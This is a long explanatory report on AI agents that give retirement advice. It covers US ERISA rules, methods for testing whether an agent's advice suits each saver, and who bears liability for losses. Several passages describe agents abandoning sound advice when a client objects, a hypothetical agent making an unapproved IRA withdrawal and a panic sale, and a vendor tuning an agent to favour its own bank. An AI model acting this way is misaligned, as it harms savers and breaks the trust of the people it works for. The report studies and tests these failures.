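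That flexibility could help the vendor with the affiliated bank. The rule against favouring an adviser's own products compares them with other available options, "if any". If the IRA offered only the vendor's bank for cash, the model could not favour it over a rival bank. But putting 30% in cash could still inappropriately favour an option that earned the vendor's group more than shares or bonds would. The terms must also be at least as good as those of an arm's-length deal, which would be hard to show if the bank paid 2 percentage points less than a money market fund.

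Under the exemption, a certified model could divide the $400,000 among the old plan's funds, or invest it once it had reached an IRA, but the exemption does not clearly cover a recommendation to move the money. It covers investments available under the plan, and in 2011 the department declined to settle how the self-dealing bans applied to rollover advice. The department's 2020 exemption covers rollovers but excludes advice that software gives alone. Neither exemption would clearly protect the vendor if it stood to gain from the rollover and was a fiduciary when its agent recommended it.

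Automatic trading is allowed only within limits too narrow for an agent that reconsiders the portfolio every morning. A saver can approve rebalancing in advance if they know what will trigger it and which investments the adviser will use. If the adviser chooses the investments, the saver must generally have at least 30 days to object. A change to a different mix of assets requires the saver's active approval.

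### Level fees as an alternative

Fee levelling would suit a free-running agent better because it requires no certificate, so the vendor could update the agent without waiting for an expert. The advice must still follow accepted investment theories and consider fees and the saver's information. Audits, disclosures and records are also still required, and the saver must still direct any trades.

The limit on pay is weak because it applies to the adviser but not to an affiliate that gives no advice. The vendor could charge a flat subscription while its sister bank earned $2,400 a year on the saver's cash, as long as the bank did not reward the vendor for recommending it. The department rejected requests to extend the limit to affiliates.

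The rule also bars bonuses and promotions that depend on what savers buy, which removes a human adviser's incentive to favour the bank. An AI agent is not paid, so the vendor's group could tune it to increase the bank's deposits without making a forbidden payment, although the tuning would probably breach ERISA's general duty of loyalty.

### How much firms have used the exemption

The department predicted that better advice under the 2011 rule would save investors $7 billion to $18 billion a year, at a cost of $2 billion to $5 billion. It also assumed that computer advice on an IRA would cost 0.15% of the balance a year, half the price of a human adviser. On a $400,000 balance, that would be $600 instead of $1,200.

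Nobody appears to have published a count of the firms that use the exemption, and the Department of Labor has little data to count from because advisers generally don't have to report that they rely on it. The department's paperwork filings use assumed numbers of firms to estimate costs. *Statutory Exemption for the Provision of Investment Advice to Participants and Beneficiaries* (2017) uses 9,946 firms. The 2021 filing uses 11,396, and the 2024 filing, under the same title as the 2017 one, uses 8,938. In 2021, the department assumed that half of all firms advising plans and IRAs would use the exemption, citing feedback from the industry. Between the 2021 and 2024 filings, the number of firms fell by 22% while the number of plans rose by 50%, to 125,505. These changes reflect the method of estimation more than actual use.

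The other evidence suggests modest use, at least early on. About three months after the rule took effect, BenefitsPRO (2012) called it "little known". Large firms already had an alternative. PLANSPONSOR's *IMHO* column on the SunAmerica opinion recalls that almost every large 401(k) provider seemed to put together a similar programme in the months after the opinion appeared. Groom Law Group (2022) describes the SunAmerica approach as commonly used, along with arrangements that level an adviser's fees or offset them against what it earns from funds. Congress kept these older options available in 2006, so a provider that already used one had little reason to pay for a certificate and a yearly audit.

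Many firms also needed no exemption because they avoided becoming fiduciaries. BenefitsPRO described non-fiduciary status as the norm at large brokerage firms in 2012. The vendor of a chat assistant can also avoid fiduciary status today by giving a saver only one-off advice, which the five-part test does not cover.

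## Testing whether an agent's advice suits the saver

A vendor that avoids fiduciary status may still want to know whether its agent gives good advice, and an employer choosing an agent for its 401(k) has to find out. Suitability is the fit between a recommendation and a particular saver's finances, goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk. An agent could answer every general question about IRAs correctly and still give a saver unsuitable advice. A tester therefore has to present the agent with savers whose circumstances the tester knows and check whether the advice fits them.

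### Building the savers and an answer key

The best source of client profiles is data on real households. *Same Person, Different Advice* used 800 households from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a national US survey, so its clients had realistic combinations of age, income and wealth. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) generated 1,000 artificial clients and made their characteristics nearly independent, so that a young client was about as likely as an old one to have large savings. This makes it easier to see which characteristics affect the advice, but it can't show how often an agent would fail its real users, so a thorough test needs both kinds of sample.

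Testers should also give the agent the kind of message that savers write. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice (*AI Financial Advice*, 2026). The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. An agent that does well with a complete one-page profile may do badly with a message like that.

Before the first run, a panel of experienced advisers should write an answer key for each saver. The key lists the facts the agent has to obtain, the range of acceptable advice, and the mistakes that count as serious. It gives a range because, as Ross and Lo point out, reasonable advisers disagree about exact allocations. If the panel set the range after seeing the agent's advice, it might accept a poor recommendation because the agent explained it fluently.

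Suppose the saver with $400,000 left the job at 57 and will need $30,000 before turning 59½. The key might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| What the tester scores | Acceptable | Serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts gathered | Departure date, spending plans, the old plan's charges, other savings, debts | Recommends a rollover without the departure date |
| Recommendation | At least $30,000 stays in the old plan until 59½; 40% to 60% of the total in shares | Full rollover, or more than 80% in shares |
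| Action | Drafts the forms and waits for approval | Submits a form or places a trade without approval |

The result depends heavily on how wide a range the panel accepts. If it accepted anything from 20% to 80% in shares, nearly every agent would pass.

### An agent that has to ask

A second language model can play the saver. *CXBench* (2026) uses this method to test customer-service agents. The simulated customer answers from a private set of facts and sees the agent's messages and draft forms, but not the agent's tool use. In a retirement test, the simulated saver would give the departure date only if asked. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxBench*, still in development in July 2026, is meant to test whether agents preparing tax returns ask for missing information.

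Simulated savers can be clearer and better informed than real ones. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), some people who talked to a chatbot adviser confused growth stocks with value stocks and gave contradictory answers. Some simulated savers should make the same mistakes.

Testers can also compare a simulator with real people. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) stops a real conversation just before the customer replies, has the simulator write that reply, and compares it with the customer's actual reply. It also simulates whole conversations, which makes faults easier to spot. But if one of these looks unrealistic, the cause may be the simulated assistant rather than the simulated customer.

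The tester should score the facts gathered, the recommendation and the action separately. An agent that never asks for the departure date may be right by chance when it recommends leaving the money in the plan, but it would fail the next saver. The tester also should not rely on the simulated saver's approval alone. In *CXBench*, the customer confirms only that the draft matches its facts, and the researchers check required disclosures and other obligations after the agent has acted.

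Tests should score the final recommendation as well as the conversation that led to it. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on financial questions with many different simulated clients. Models scored slightly higher with clients who had distinct personalities than with neutral ones, mainly because longer conversations gave the models more chances to mention something on the experts' checklist. Later replies could still make the final advice worse.

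### Changing one fact at a time

The tester should then try the agent on pairs of savers who differ in a single respect. In some pairs the difference should change the advice, in a direction the panel decides beforehand, and in others it should leave the advice unchanged.

| Difference | Example | Expected effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Needs the money at 60, or at 70 | Fewer shares for the saver who needs it at 60 |
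| Debt | Owes $25,000 on credit cards, or nothing | Addresses the debt before new investments |
| Tax status | Left the job at 53, or at 56 | Warns only the saver who left at 56 about losing the exception from the 10% tax |
| Sex | "I am a man", or "I am a woman" | None |
| Tone | Polite, or curt | None |
| Stated confidence | "I know what I'm doing", or "I'm new to this" | Same recommendation, perhaps with a different explanation |

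The test needs both kinds of pair, because an agent that put 60% of every saver's money in shares would pass the last three rows, and one that reacted to every word might pass the first three.

Studies of current and recent models have found problems of both sorts. Ross and Lo had GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models build portfolios from a menu of 20 investment products, then used simple statistical models to find which client facts best predicted the portfolios. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income mattered very little. The full GPT-5.4's portfolios depended on a wider range of client facts than the others' did. Web search made portfolios more diversified, but it also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients.

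Relying on stated risk tolerance is more of a problem because people's answers change. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, 41% of the surveyed households gave a different answer two years later. Where the answer had changed, the seven models moved their recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, although every other fact about the household stayed the same. For a household with $400,000 in savings, that is a shift of $96,000 to $140,000. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some of these people probably had good reasons for changing their answers.

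Telling the models that such answers are unreliable had the side effect of raising the share of stocks from 4% to 22% in portfolios for clients who had refused all risk. Asking the client one clarifying question worked much better. It cut the swing caused by a mistaken answer from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded fully when the client confirmed a real change. The clients' replies were scripted and unambiguous, so real conversations would probably go less smoothly.

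Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended more shares to men than to women. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third remained when prompts differed only in a label such as "I am a man." Women live longer on average, which if anything is a reason for them to hold more shares. Labels for race made almost no difference.

Models also change their advice under pressure from clients. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, the loss of good points from the final advice was 9.0 percentage points larger with sceptical and contrarian clients than with other clients. In one case, GPT-6 Astra recommended put options, which gain value when a share price falls, to protect a client's holdings. The model withdrew the recommendation after the client objected without offering new facts. Of the 17 models that began with the experts' preferred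 answer to that question, 16 abandoned it. Some of the alternatives may have been reasonable, but the client's objection was not a reason to switch to them.

A small bias, such as a one-point gap between men and women, can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs. The tester therefore needs many pairs, counted the same way as in the test for vendor steering.

### What 300 clean runs prove

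Suppose an agent advises 300 savers, drawn at random from its users, without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the agent has 300,000 users, slightly more than Robinhood's automated service had in April 2026, up to about 3,000 of them could still receive seriously bad advice.

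A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.

| Independent runs without a serious failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | People among 300,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 28,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 30 |

A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%, so a vendor shouldn't dismiss one bad run as a fluke.

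The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but they often aren't. A tester who runs 30 savers ten times each gets 300 results but learns about only 30 savers. Repeats add little. *Same Person, Different Advice* found that asking the same question twice changed the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of runs per saver and r is the correlation between them. With ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55. The limit is then roughly 5%, or 16,000 people. If no runs fail, the tester can't estimate the correlation from failures and has to use milder errors instead.

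A single error can also affect many savers. Suppose the agent has the wrong rule for people who leave a job at 55 or later, and so gives bad advice to everyone the rule affects. If they are 0.5% of users, that is 1,500 people. A random sample of 300 users would miss all of them 22% of the time, and a set of hand-written profiles would always miss them if its author had not thought of the rule. Human advisers also get rules wrong, but they don't all make the same mistake, so each mistake affects fewer clients.

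Updating the model makes a test result even less reliable, since newer models are not always better at this work. On the financial tasks used by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.60 out of 100 and GPT-6 Sol scored only 36.00. A vendor that relied on old test results when switching from the first model to the second would not know how often its agent now failed.

Rerunning the test after each update need not cost much. The main audit in *Same Person, Different Advice* and its checks took 47,264 requests and about $98 in fees. Testing full conversations costs more, but the largest expense is probably the panel's time, and the vendor can reuse an answer key. The vendor should still reserve some unused savers for each new version, since developers may tune an agent, even unintentionally, to cases from earlier tests.

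### From four investors to current models

Early studies were much smaller. Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023), in *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, concluded that GPT-4 could give suitable advice. According to CXO Advisory, they tested it on four investor profiles: a 30-year-old with a 40-year horizon and a 60-year-old with a five-year horizon, each with high or low risk tolerance. GPT-4 suggested only low-cost funds from well-known managers, as TU Dresden (2023) reported. On market data from December 2016 to May 2023, its portfolios earned more relative to their risk than a US robo-adviser's in all four cases.

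However, the portfolios favoured the investor's home market, the United States, and changed little with the investor's horizon. US shares did very well in those years, so the good results may partly reflect the bias towards them. The study also covered only four investors, so it provides little evidence of how often GPT-4 would fail.

*Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?* (Lo and Ross, 2024) lists four problems that developers had yet to solve: expertise in the field, tailoring that expertise to the user, trustworthiness and ethics, and compliance with regulation. Lo has since become more optimistic. According to MIT Sloan, he now thinks that ChatGPT can offer reliable, individualised advice, but that users should cross-check it.

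Takayanagi and colleagues tested the tailoring with 64 participants and kept valid data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short narrative, talked to an adviser built on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, and then ranked four stocks. The researchers measured the correlation between each participant's ranking and an expert's, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

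Without information about the investor, the adviser barely helped (the correlation was 0.11). With a profile drawn from an earlier conversation, the correlation rose to 0.48 if that conversation had captured most of the investor's preferences, but fell to −0.23 if it had not, which means the participants tended to prefer the wrong stocks. Current models are far more capable than the one in this study, but the finding is a good reason to score the facts an agent gathers as well as its recommendation.

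Today's best models do well on set questions about retirement. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), two of the six closed models answered every question on retirement planning and pensions correctly, and the weakest of the six scored 65%. The open models scored between 30% and 55%. Conversations are harder, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the best financial score in *PersonaChatBench* with 64.64. Responses were scored against experts' checklists, so this doesn't mean that the model failed 35% of clients.

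Tax decides many rollovers, and it is still a weak point for AI models. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested models on 51 fairly simple personal returns and found that they used the wrong tax tables, miscalculated and misjudged eligibility. Models have improved since then. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, the best score is 87.97% for calculations but only 73.18% for forms and filings. Scores for finding the right rule vary widely, with GLM 5.3 at 81.29% and GPT-5.5 at 44.23%.

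Columbia DAPLab tested nine current models on filing tax returns, and the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.0% on the ranking measure. The stronger models' errors clustered in a few areas. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. A random sample of savers is least reassuring when errors cluster like this, because the agent's advice would pass for most savers but often fail for those with one particular problem. Access to the tax authority's documents raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 7.3 percentage points, so a vendor should test the agent with the same documents it will have in use.

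### Human advisers and target-date funds

An agent that fails some savers may still be better than what they would otherwise have. In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) surveyed 190 professional advisers at private banks in Western Europe. The advisers chose one of seven portfolios, from very safe to very risky, for each of ten fictional clients. Those who held riskier portfolios themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest ones. The holdings they reported for their real clients showed the same tendency, though it weakened with age and experience. A client's needs don't depend on the adviser's own portfolio, so this is a failure of suitability.

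The published version of the study compared the advisers with nine language models. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. Some newer models took more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' recommendations.

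The study estimated that £100,000 would grow over 20 years to £230,700 under the average human recommendation and to £189,100 under the most cautious AI's. But the human advisers' typical fee of 1% a year would reduce their figure to £190,300, almost the same as the AI's.

These figures show which portfolio would probably grow more, but that portfolio may not suit the client. A 58-year-old who needs $40,000 a year until a pension starts might be right to choose the one likely to grow less. The surveyed advisers also worked for very rich people, more than a third of whom had over $30 million, and the survey took place in 2019 and early 2020.

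Human advisers may be better at finding out what a client wants. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, a human expert identified 85% of the investors' preferences and the chatbots identified 70%. The difference came mostly from one investor, a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies. The chatbots identified only 53% of that investor's preferences, little better than guessing. The comparison is based on one expert and nine conversations.

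*Same Person, Different Advice* cites earlier research in which human advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. It also cites a study in which a model's advice responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advice did. Human advisers may therefore personalise too little, while models may put too much weight on a saver's stated risk tolerance.

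A target-date fund is a simpler alternative, and many 401(k)s already offer one. It holds a mix of shares and bonds that becomes safer as a chosen retirement year approaches. That year is the only fact about the saver it takes into account, and it rarely changes with the saver's mood. GPT-5.2 gave broadly similar advice in simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues. It put about 65% in shares on average and reduced that proportion after the age of 45, though less steeply than a typical target-date fund.

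Another simple alternative did even better in *ShiJianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 27 types of investor in the Chinese fund market from 2021 to 2026, calibrated on the behaviour of 7,199 real users. A set of fixed rules based on each investor's profile scored 64.85 for investment results and risk control. GPT-5, the best language model on this measure, scored 64.10, and generic rules of prudence scored 60.49. Most of the benefit seems to have come from using the profile at all, which ordinary software can do.

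A tester should compare the agent's portfolios with those that a target-date fund and a fixed set of rules would give the same savers. If the agent's portfolios are no better, its value has to come from answering questions that the fund cannot, such as whether to roll over a 401(k) or pay off a debt first.

### When people prefer the worse adviser

Savers' own ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of test. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants trusted the personalised adviser about as much as the one that had no information about them. The researchers also tested the chatbot with an extroverted and a conscientious personality. Participants ranked the stocks less accurately after talking to the extroverted version (a correlation of 0.12 with the expert's ranking, against 0.26 for the conscientious one), yet they were more willing to use it again.

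Deng and colleagues measured something similar across 20 models by scoring how well each met the needs that clients expressed, such as a request for a plainer explanation. In financial advice, GPT-6 Luna had the highest score on this measure, 90.09, but the second-lowest score for the advice itself, 35.65. GPT-6 Luna also did most of the grading, and models tend to score their own answers higher, so its high score may be inflated. But GPT-6 Sol had nearly the same combination of scores.

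In *ShiJianBench*, a judge model rated the content of DeepSeek V4's advice at 80.98 and that of the fixed rules at 56.28, although the rules produced slightly better results for investors. A vendor that chose between versions of its agent by asking users or a judge model which replies they liked could easily pick the version that gives worse advice.

### Decades of advice, and a crash

No test has followed savers who took an agent's advice for decades, because such agents have existed for only a few years. Choukhmane and colleagues came closest by simulating 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. By 65, they typically had more than $1 million. But under that advice they cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid it, and spent too little in retirement. Their portfolios also drifted with the market instead of being rebalanced.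 A more detailed prompt improved the advice on spending but not on rebalancing.

That simulation used a single model with no memory of earlier conversations, and assumed that people followed its advice. A real saver would get advice from dozens of model versions over 40 years and ignore some of it. The agent might also carry over a mistaken fact from one year to the next, which a test made up of separate conversations can't detect.

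There is even less evidence about crashes. *ShiJianBench* covers a falling Chinese market from February 2021 to October 2022, and three general-purpose models scored better overall in that period than a neutral information service. But the investors were simulated, and the models may have learned from their training data how the market moved in those years.

A tester can invent a crash to avoid that problem. The simulated saver might report that the account has fallen from $400,000 to $260,000 and insist on selling everything. Models tend to give way to sceptical clients, which suggests that some agents would agree. It is harder to test what happens when hundreds of thousands of savers consult the same agent on the same day. If it told most of them to sell, and they did, their sales could push prices down further. A test that simulates one saver at a time, with prices that don't respond to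 sales, would miss this.

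## Who answers when an agent causes a loss

Even an agent that passes every suitability test will cost some savers money through its own mistakes. A saver can't recover the loss from the software, so they have to find a person or company that owed them a duty and failed to meet it. Several firms may be involved between the model and the account, and each has reasons to blame another.

### Software as an instrument

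An AI agent has no legal personality. It cannot own property, sign a contract or defend a lawsuit, so a court could neither order it to pay nor collect anything from it.

The common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, leads to the same result. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent must consent to act for a principal and under the principal's control, and both parties must be able to hold rights and incur obligations. A comment on this rule classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so the law treats software that sells a saver's funds as a tool rather than an agent.

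In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes this as the apparent consensus, but notes that the comment applies only "at present" and cites a single article in support. Some scholars would treat a computer like a human agent whenever someone uses it like one. Others object that the relationship would barely resemble agency. A compromise is to apply more of agency law as software becomes more autonomous.

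Kolt uses agency law to analyse AI agents but does not try to apply it to them directly. The comparison helps with interpreting instructions. A human agent has to read them as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask for clarification. A saver who wrote "protect my savings" probably did not want the agent to sell everything after prices fell. The comparison also helps with subcontracting, because a human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. By analogy, a deployer that builds its product on another company's model should answer to the saver for the model's mistakes.

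Principals control human agents with pay, supervision and the threat of penalties, but these work less well on AI agents. Kolt points out that software doesn't respond to money unless someone designs it to, may act too fast for people to watch, and often fails through incompetence rather than disloyalty. A designer could make an agent respond to gains and losses in its own assets, but that would create the conflict of interest that the duty of loyalty exists to prevent.

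Attribution is a bigger problem for the saver. Agency law makes principals responsible for what their agents do with authority, which protects outsiders. But the most likely victim of an AI agent's bad trade is the person using it. A saver can sue a human stockbroker who betrays them, but if the AI agent is only an instrument, the saver seems to have made the trade themselves. The Restatement leaves room to dispute who the user is. When a broker runs an agent on its own systems to serve customers, the broker is arguably using the software as much as the customer is.

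Attribution could also increase the saver's taxes. An IRA loses its tax status if its owner enters into a prohibited transaction, such as borrowing from it, and the law treats the whole balance as withdrawn. If an agent with access to several accounts lent $5,000 from the IRA to the saver's business, the tax authorities could treat the loan as the saver's act. On a $400,000 balance, the 10% early-withdrawal tax alone would be $40,000.

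### A bad sale and a bad transfer

Suppose the saver, still 58, has rolled the $400,000 into a traditional IRA and holds $280,000 of it in shares and bonds. Prices fall by 15%, and the agent sells them all for $238,000. Prices return to their old level before the agent buys back, so the saver has lost $42,000. The agent also moves $50,000 from the IRA to an ordinary savings account because it pays more interest than the IRA's cash option. The law treats this transfer as a withdrawal. If the saver pays income tax at 22%, the bill is $11,000, plus $5,000 for the 10% tax on early withdrawals.

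The sale is easier to defend than the transfer. Courts judge care by how a decision was made, and selling in a falling market is not careless in itself. But no competent adviser would have made the transfer without warning the saver about the tax. Still, a court might award less than $16,000, because the saver would eventually have owed income tax on the $50,000 anyway. The saver can also usually undo the transfer by returning the money to an IRA within 60 days, though only once in any 12 months. A company would therefore blame a saver who had ignored its notification.

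How the loss could happen depends on the arrangement. A chat assistant (A) could only recommend the sale and the withdrawal. A robo-adviser (B) could sell, but would normally pay money out only at the client's request. An agent connected to a broker (C) could do both if the broker's permissions allowed it. A managed account in a 401(k) (D) could make the bad sale but not withdraw the money, so the saver would lose $42,000 and owe no tax.

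### Who should bear the loss?

When several parties contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

On that test, a large **developer** is an obvious candidate because it trained the model, has the most evidence about how the model fails, and can correct a fault for everyone at once. But it may have sold a general-purpose model without knowing the saver's goals, the deployer's instructions or the broker's permissions. Holding it liable for every use would be like holding a spreadsheet company liable for every bad budget. Ignorance is a much weaker defence in arrangement A if the developer runs the finance feature itself and its assistant has read the saver's accounts.

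The **deployer** chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided what it could do. It could have blocked any transfer out of an IRA with a few lines of ordinary code. It can reply that it bought the model from a reputable developer, could not inspect it, and warned savers about errors. That reply would not satisfy the Restatement's rule that principals are liable if they were negligent in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests that lawmakers could create a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

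Under the Restatement, agents with special skills also owe more care, so a retirement agent would face a higher standard than a general assistant. Kolt warns that such a rule might discourage rich developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to smaller firms. Savers could then win their cases against firms that cannot pay. If one fault cost 1,000 savers $58,000 each, the losses would total $58 million.

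A registered adviser, as in arrangement B, is least able to deny responsibility because it agreed to manage the money. It cannot blame its software, since the firm, not the software, is the adviser. Its best defence is that the decision was reasonable, for example because the saver had said they could not tolerate a loss of more than 15%.

The **broker** is the last party that can stop an order. Inskip found that one of Webull's connections comes with a $10,000 limit per order, while TradeStation makes customers confirm every order. The broker Public gives customers no way to set a cap. Under Webull's limit, the agent would have needed 24 orders to sell $238,000 of investments, so the saver might have noticed in time. A broker would find it hard to call the loss unforeseeable, because FINRA has warned that agents may exceed their authority.

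A broker that only executes orders generally has no duty to judge whether they are wise. Human customers also sell everything after the market falls, and most would object if their broker refused. This is a good defence for a broker that receives orders from an outside agent, but a poor one for a broker that supplied the agent.

The **employer** matters mainly in arrangement D, where it chose the managed account provider and may have enrolled the worker by default. But it can argue that it hired a qualified firm because it was not an expert itself.

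The argument for holding the saver responsible is that they picked the agent, wrote the instructions and may have switched off approvals. The saver can reply that they wanted help because they lacked expertise, and that approving a strategy is different from approving a sale. In most states, a negligent saver can still recover part of the loss. If a court found the saver 30% at fault, it would reduce $58,000 in damages to $40,600. Some states bar recovery once the claimant's share of the fault reaches half or more.

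### How ERISA assigns responsibility

ERISA largely settles who is liable for losses in a 401(k). A fiduciary that breaches its duties is personally liable for the plan's resulting losses and must give up any profit it made by using the plan's assets. A member of an employer's investment committee could therefore lose their own house and savings, unless insurance or the employer covers the claim.

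Employers can reduce their risk of liability by having the plan appoint an investment manager. The manager must be a registered adviser, a bank or an insurer, and must acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary. After a proper appointment, the plan's trustees are generally not liable for the manager's decisions, but the employer must still choose and monitor the manager prudently.

Software cannot satisfy those conditions. If an employer licensed an agent and let it choose workers' funds, and no firm accepted the role of manager, the employer would not have appointed a manager. It would probably be responsible for the agent's decisions as if they were its own.

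An employer that delegates the work can still be liable if it ignores a problem. A fiduciary is liable for another fiduciary's breach if it knowingly takes part in or conceals the breach, enables it by neglecting its own duties, or knows about it and makes no reasonable effort to remedy it. Suppose a provider tells an employer in March that a fault is making the provider's agent sell too early. If the employer does nothing, it could share liability for further losses in June.

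Section 404(c) shifts responsibility to the worker. If a plan lets workers control their own accounts and meets the Labor Department's conditions, its fiduciaries are not liable for losses that result from a worker's exercise of control. The plan must offer a broad range of investments and enough information to choose among them. Whether the rule covers an agent's trades depends on who controls the agent:

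- If a worker connects their own agent to the plan's brokerage window, the employer will argue that the agent's trades are the worker's. The view of software as an instrument supports that argument.
- If the employer supplies an assistant that pushes workers towards certain funds, the workers can argue that their control was not independent. The regulation denies protection where a fiduciary has used improper influence.
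- If a worker chooses a managed account, the manager remains liable for its own investment decisions. The regulation does not treat those decisions as a necessary result of the worker's choice.

An employer that enrols workers in a managed account by default can get similar protection if it gives them proper notice. The manager is still responsible for how it invests the money. In arrangement D, the saver would therefore claim the $42,000 mainly from the manager, and could also claim against the employer only if the employer had chosen or monitored the manager badly.

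### Can a trustee delegate to software?

State trust law sets rules for trustees who delegate investment decisions, including trustees managing retirement savings that someone left in trust. The rules do not govern a 401(k) or an IRA that a saver runs alone. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which most states have adopted, a trustee may delegate if they take reasonable care in selecting the agent, setting the terms and reviewing the agent's work. A trustee who does this is not liable for the agent's decisions.

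Palkowski argues in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that the agent could be an AI system. The act doesn't define "agent", and courts applying it have focused on how the trustee delegated rather than on who did the work. Palkowski found no state or federal statute that categorically excludes software. A trustee would have to examine the system's record, data and risk controls, limit what it may buy, and check it again whenever the model changes. Palkowski concedes that a model's opacity would make careful selection harder to prove.

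The main objection comes from the same section of the act, under which an agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care and, by accepting the work, submits to the courts of the state. Software can't owe a duty or submit to a court. If a trustee could escape liability by delegating to software, the beneficiaries would have nobody to sue when it failed.

Palkowski partly avoids this problem by calling AI a tool that leaves the trustee responsible. But a trustee who uses a tool has not delegated anything and should remain liable for the decision. It makes more sense to treat the company that supplies the agent as the delegate, provided it has accepted the job. ERISA avoids the difficulty by requiring a firm to acknowledge its role in writing before anyone else's liability ends.

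### What a disclaimer can achieve

Brokers have tried to settle in advance who is responsible. Robinhood tells customers on its product page *Put institutional power to work* that they assume all risk for orders their agent places, and it denies controlling or supervising these agents. It also tells them that "all investment decisions are yours", even when the agent trades without asking.

These terms are fairly convincing for an agent that the customer brings from outside. They are harder to reconcile with Robinhood's launch announcement, which promised that if a trade looked wrong, its support team could review "exactly what you asked the agent to do" and what it did. A broker that can reconstruct an agent's conduct after a loss will have to explain why it could not have watched for trouble earlier. Kolt cites a related warning from the philosopher Matthew Oliver that if liability depends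 on control, companies can avoid it by failing to control their software.

The same terms fit Robinhood's built-in agents badly, because the company supplies their tools and decides how they connect to accounts. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* shows how the company might defend itself, though this version is for employees testing the agent before release, and the terms for customers may differ. In it, Robinhood says that an outside developer's model generates the output and that the user directs the strategy, and it excludes liability for investment losses as far as the law allows. A dissatisfied tester's only remedy is to stop using the agent, unless the ordinary customer agreement provides another.

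Public takes a similar position on the agents that can trade in its IRAs. It tells customers that the agents do not recommend trades and only carry out plans the customers create. This claim becomes less believable as a customer's plan leaves more decisions to the agent.

An investment adviser has less freedom to write terms that limit its liability, which lawyers call hedge clauses. Akin Gump's *Hedge Clauses in Focus* quotes the SEC's 2019 view that there are "few (if any) circumstances" in which an adviser can lawfully use one to escape liability to a retail client for claims the client cannot waive. The SEC is concerned that clients will read the clause, believe they have no claim, and give up.

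A clause that limits an adviser's liability may lead to penalties even if it is carefully drafted. In January 2026, FamilyWealth Advisers and FamilyWealth Asset Management, which managed more than half a billion dollars, agreed to $150,000 in penalties, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC fines advisors $150K for contracts contradicting their compliance manuals* (2026). Their clause stated that clients kept their rights under federal and state securities laws, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *SEC targets investment advisory agreements with latest settlement*. It also left the firms liable for gross negligence and bad faith.

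The SEC still found the clause misleading. Alston & Bird (2026) reports that the SEC did not need to show that the clause had misled any client. Carlton Fields describes an earlier case against ClearPath in which the SEC said that a sentence preserving clients' rights would not necessarily protect a firm.

The October 2026 settlement with Snowden Capital Advisors, which also covered undisclosed conflicts, followed the same reasoning. According to Morrison Foerster, Snowden had adopted a policy against problematic hedge clauses but never removed them from its retail contracts.

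The SEC would probably object if a robo-adviser told its clients that they assumed all risk for its software's trades. Under a separate rule, a broker's customer cannot waive the broker's compliance with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In a 401(k), ERISA generally voids any term that relieves a fiduciary of its duties. But the SEC's position on hedge clauses, which seek to limit an adviser's liability, does not cover a developer that is not an adviser, so disclaimers are strongest where the saver already has trouble finding a fiduciary.

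### What the saver could recover

ERISA offers the best remedy. In *LaRue v. DeWolff, Boberg & Associates* (2008), a worker alleged that his employer had ignored his instructions to change his 401(k) investments, costing him about $150,000. The Supreme Court held that he could sue for the loss to his own account even though other workers' accounts were unaffected. A saver in a managed account could sue on the same basis for the $42,000, and the court could also award legal fees.

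ERISA requires a fiduciary to restore losses to the plan, but it is not clear that a worker's personal tax bill counts as such a loss. That could matter if a fiduciary's agent carelessly advised a worker to withdraw money. A developer that is not a fiduciary is largely protected from damages suits under ERISA because the Supreme Court limited such claims in *Mertens v. Hewitt Associates* (1993).

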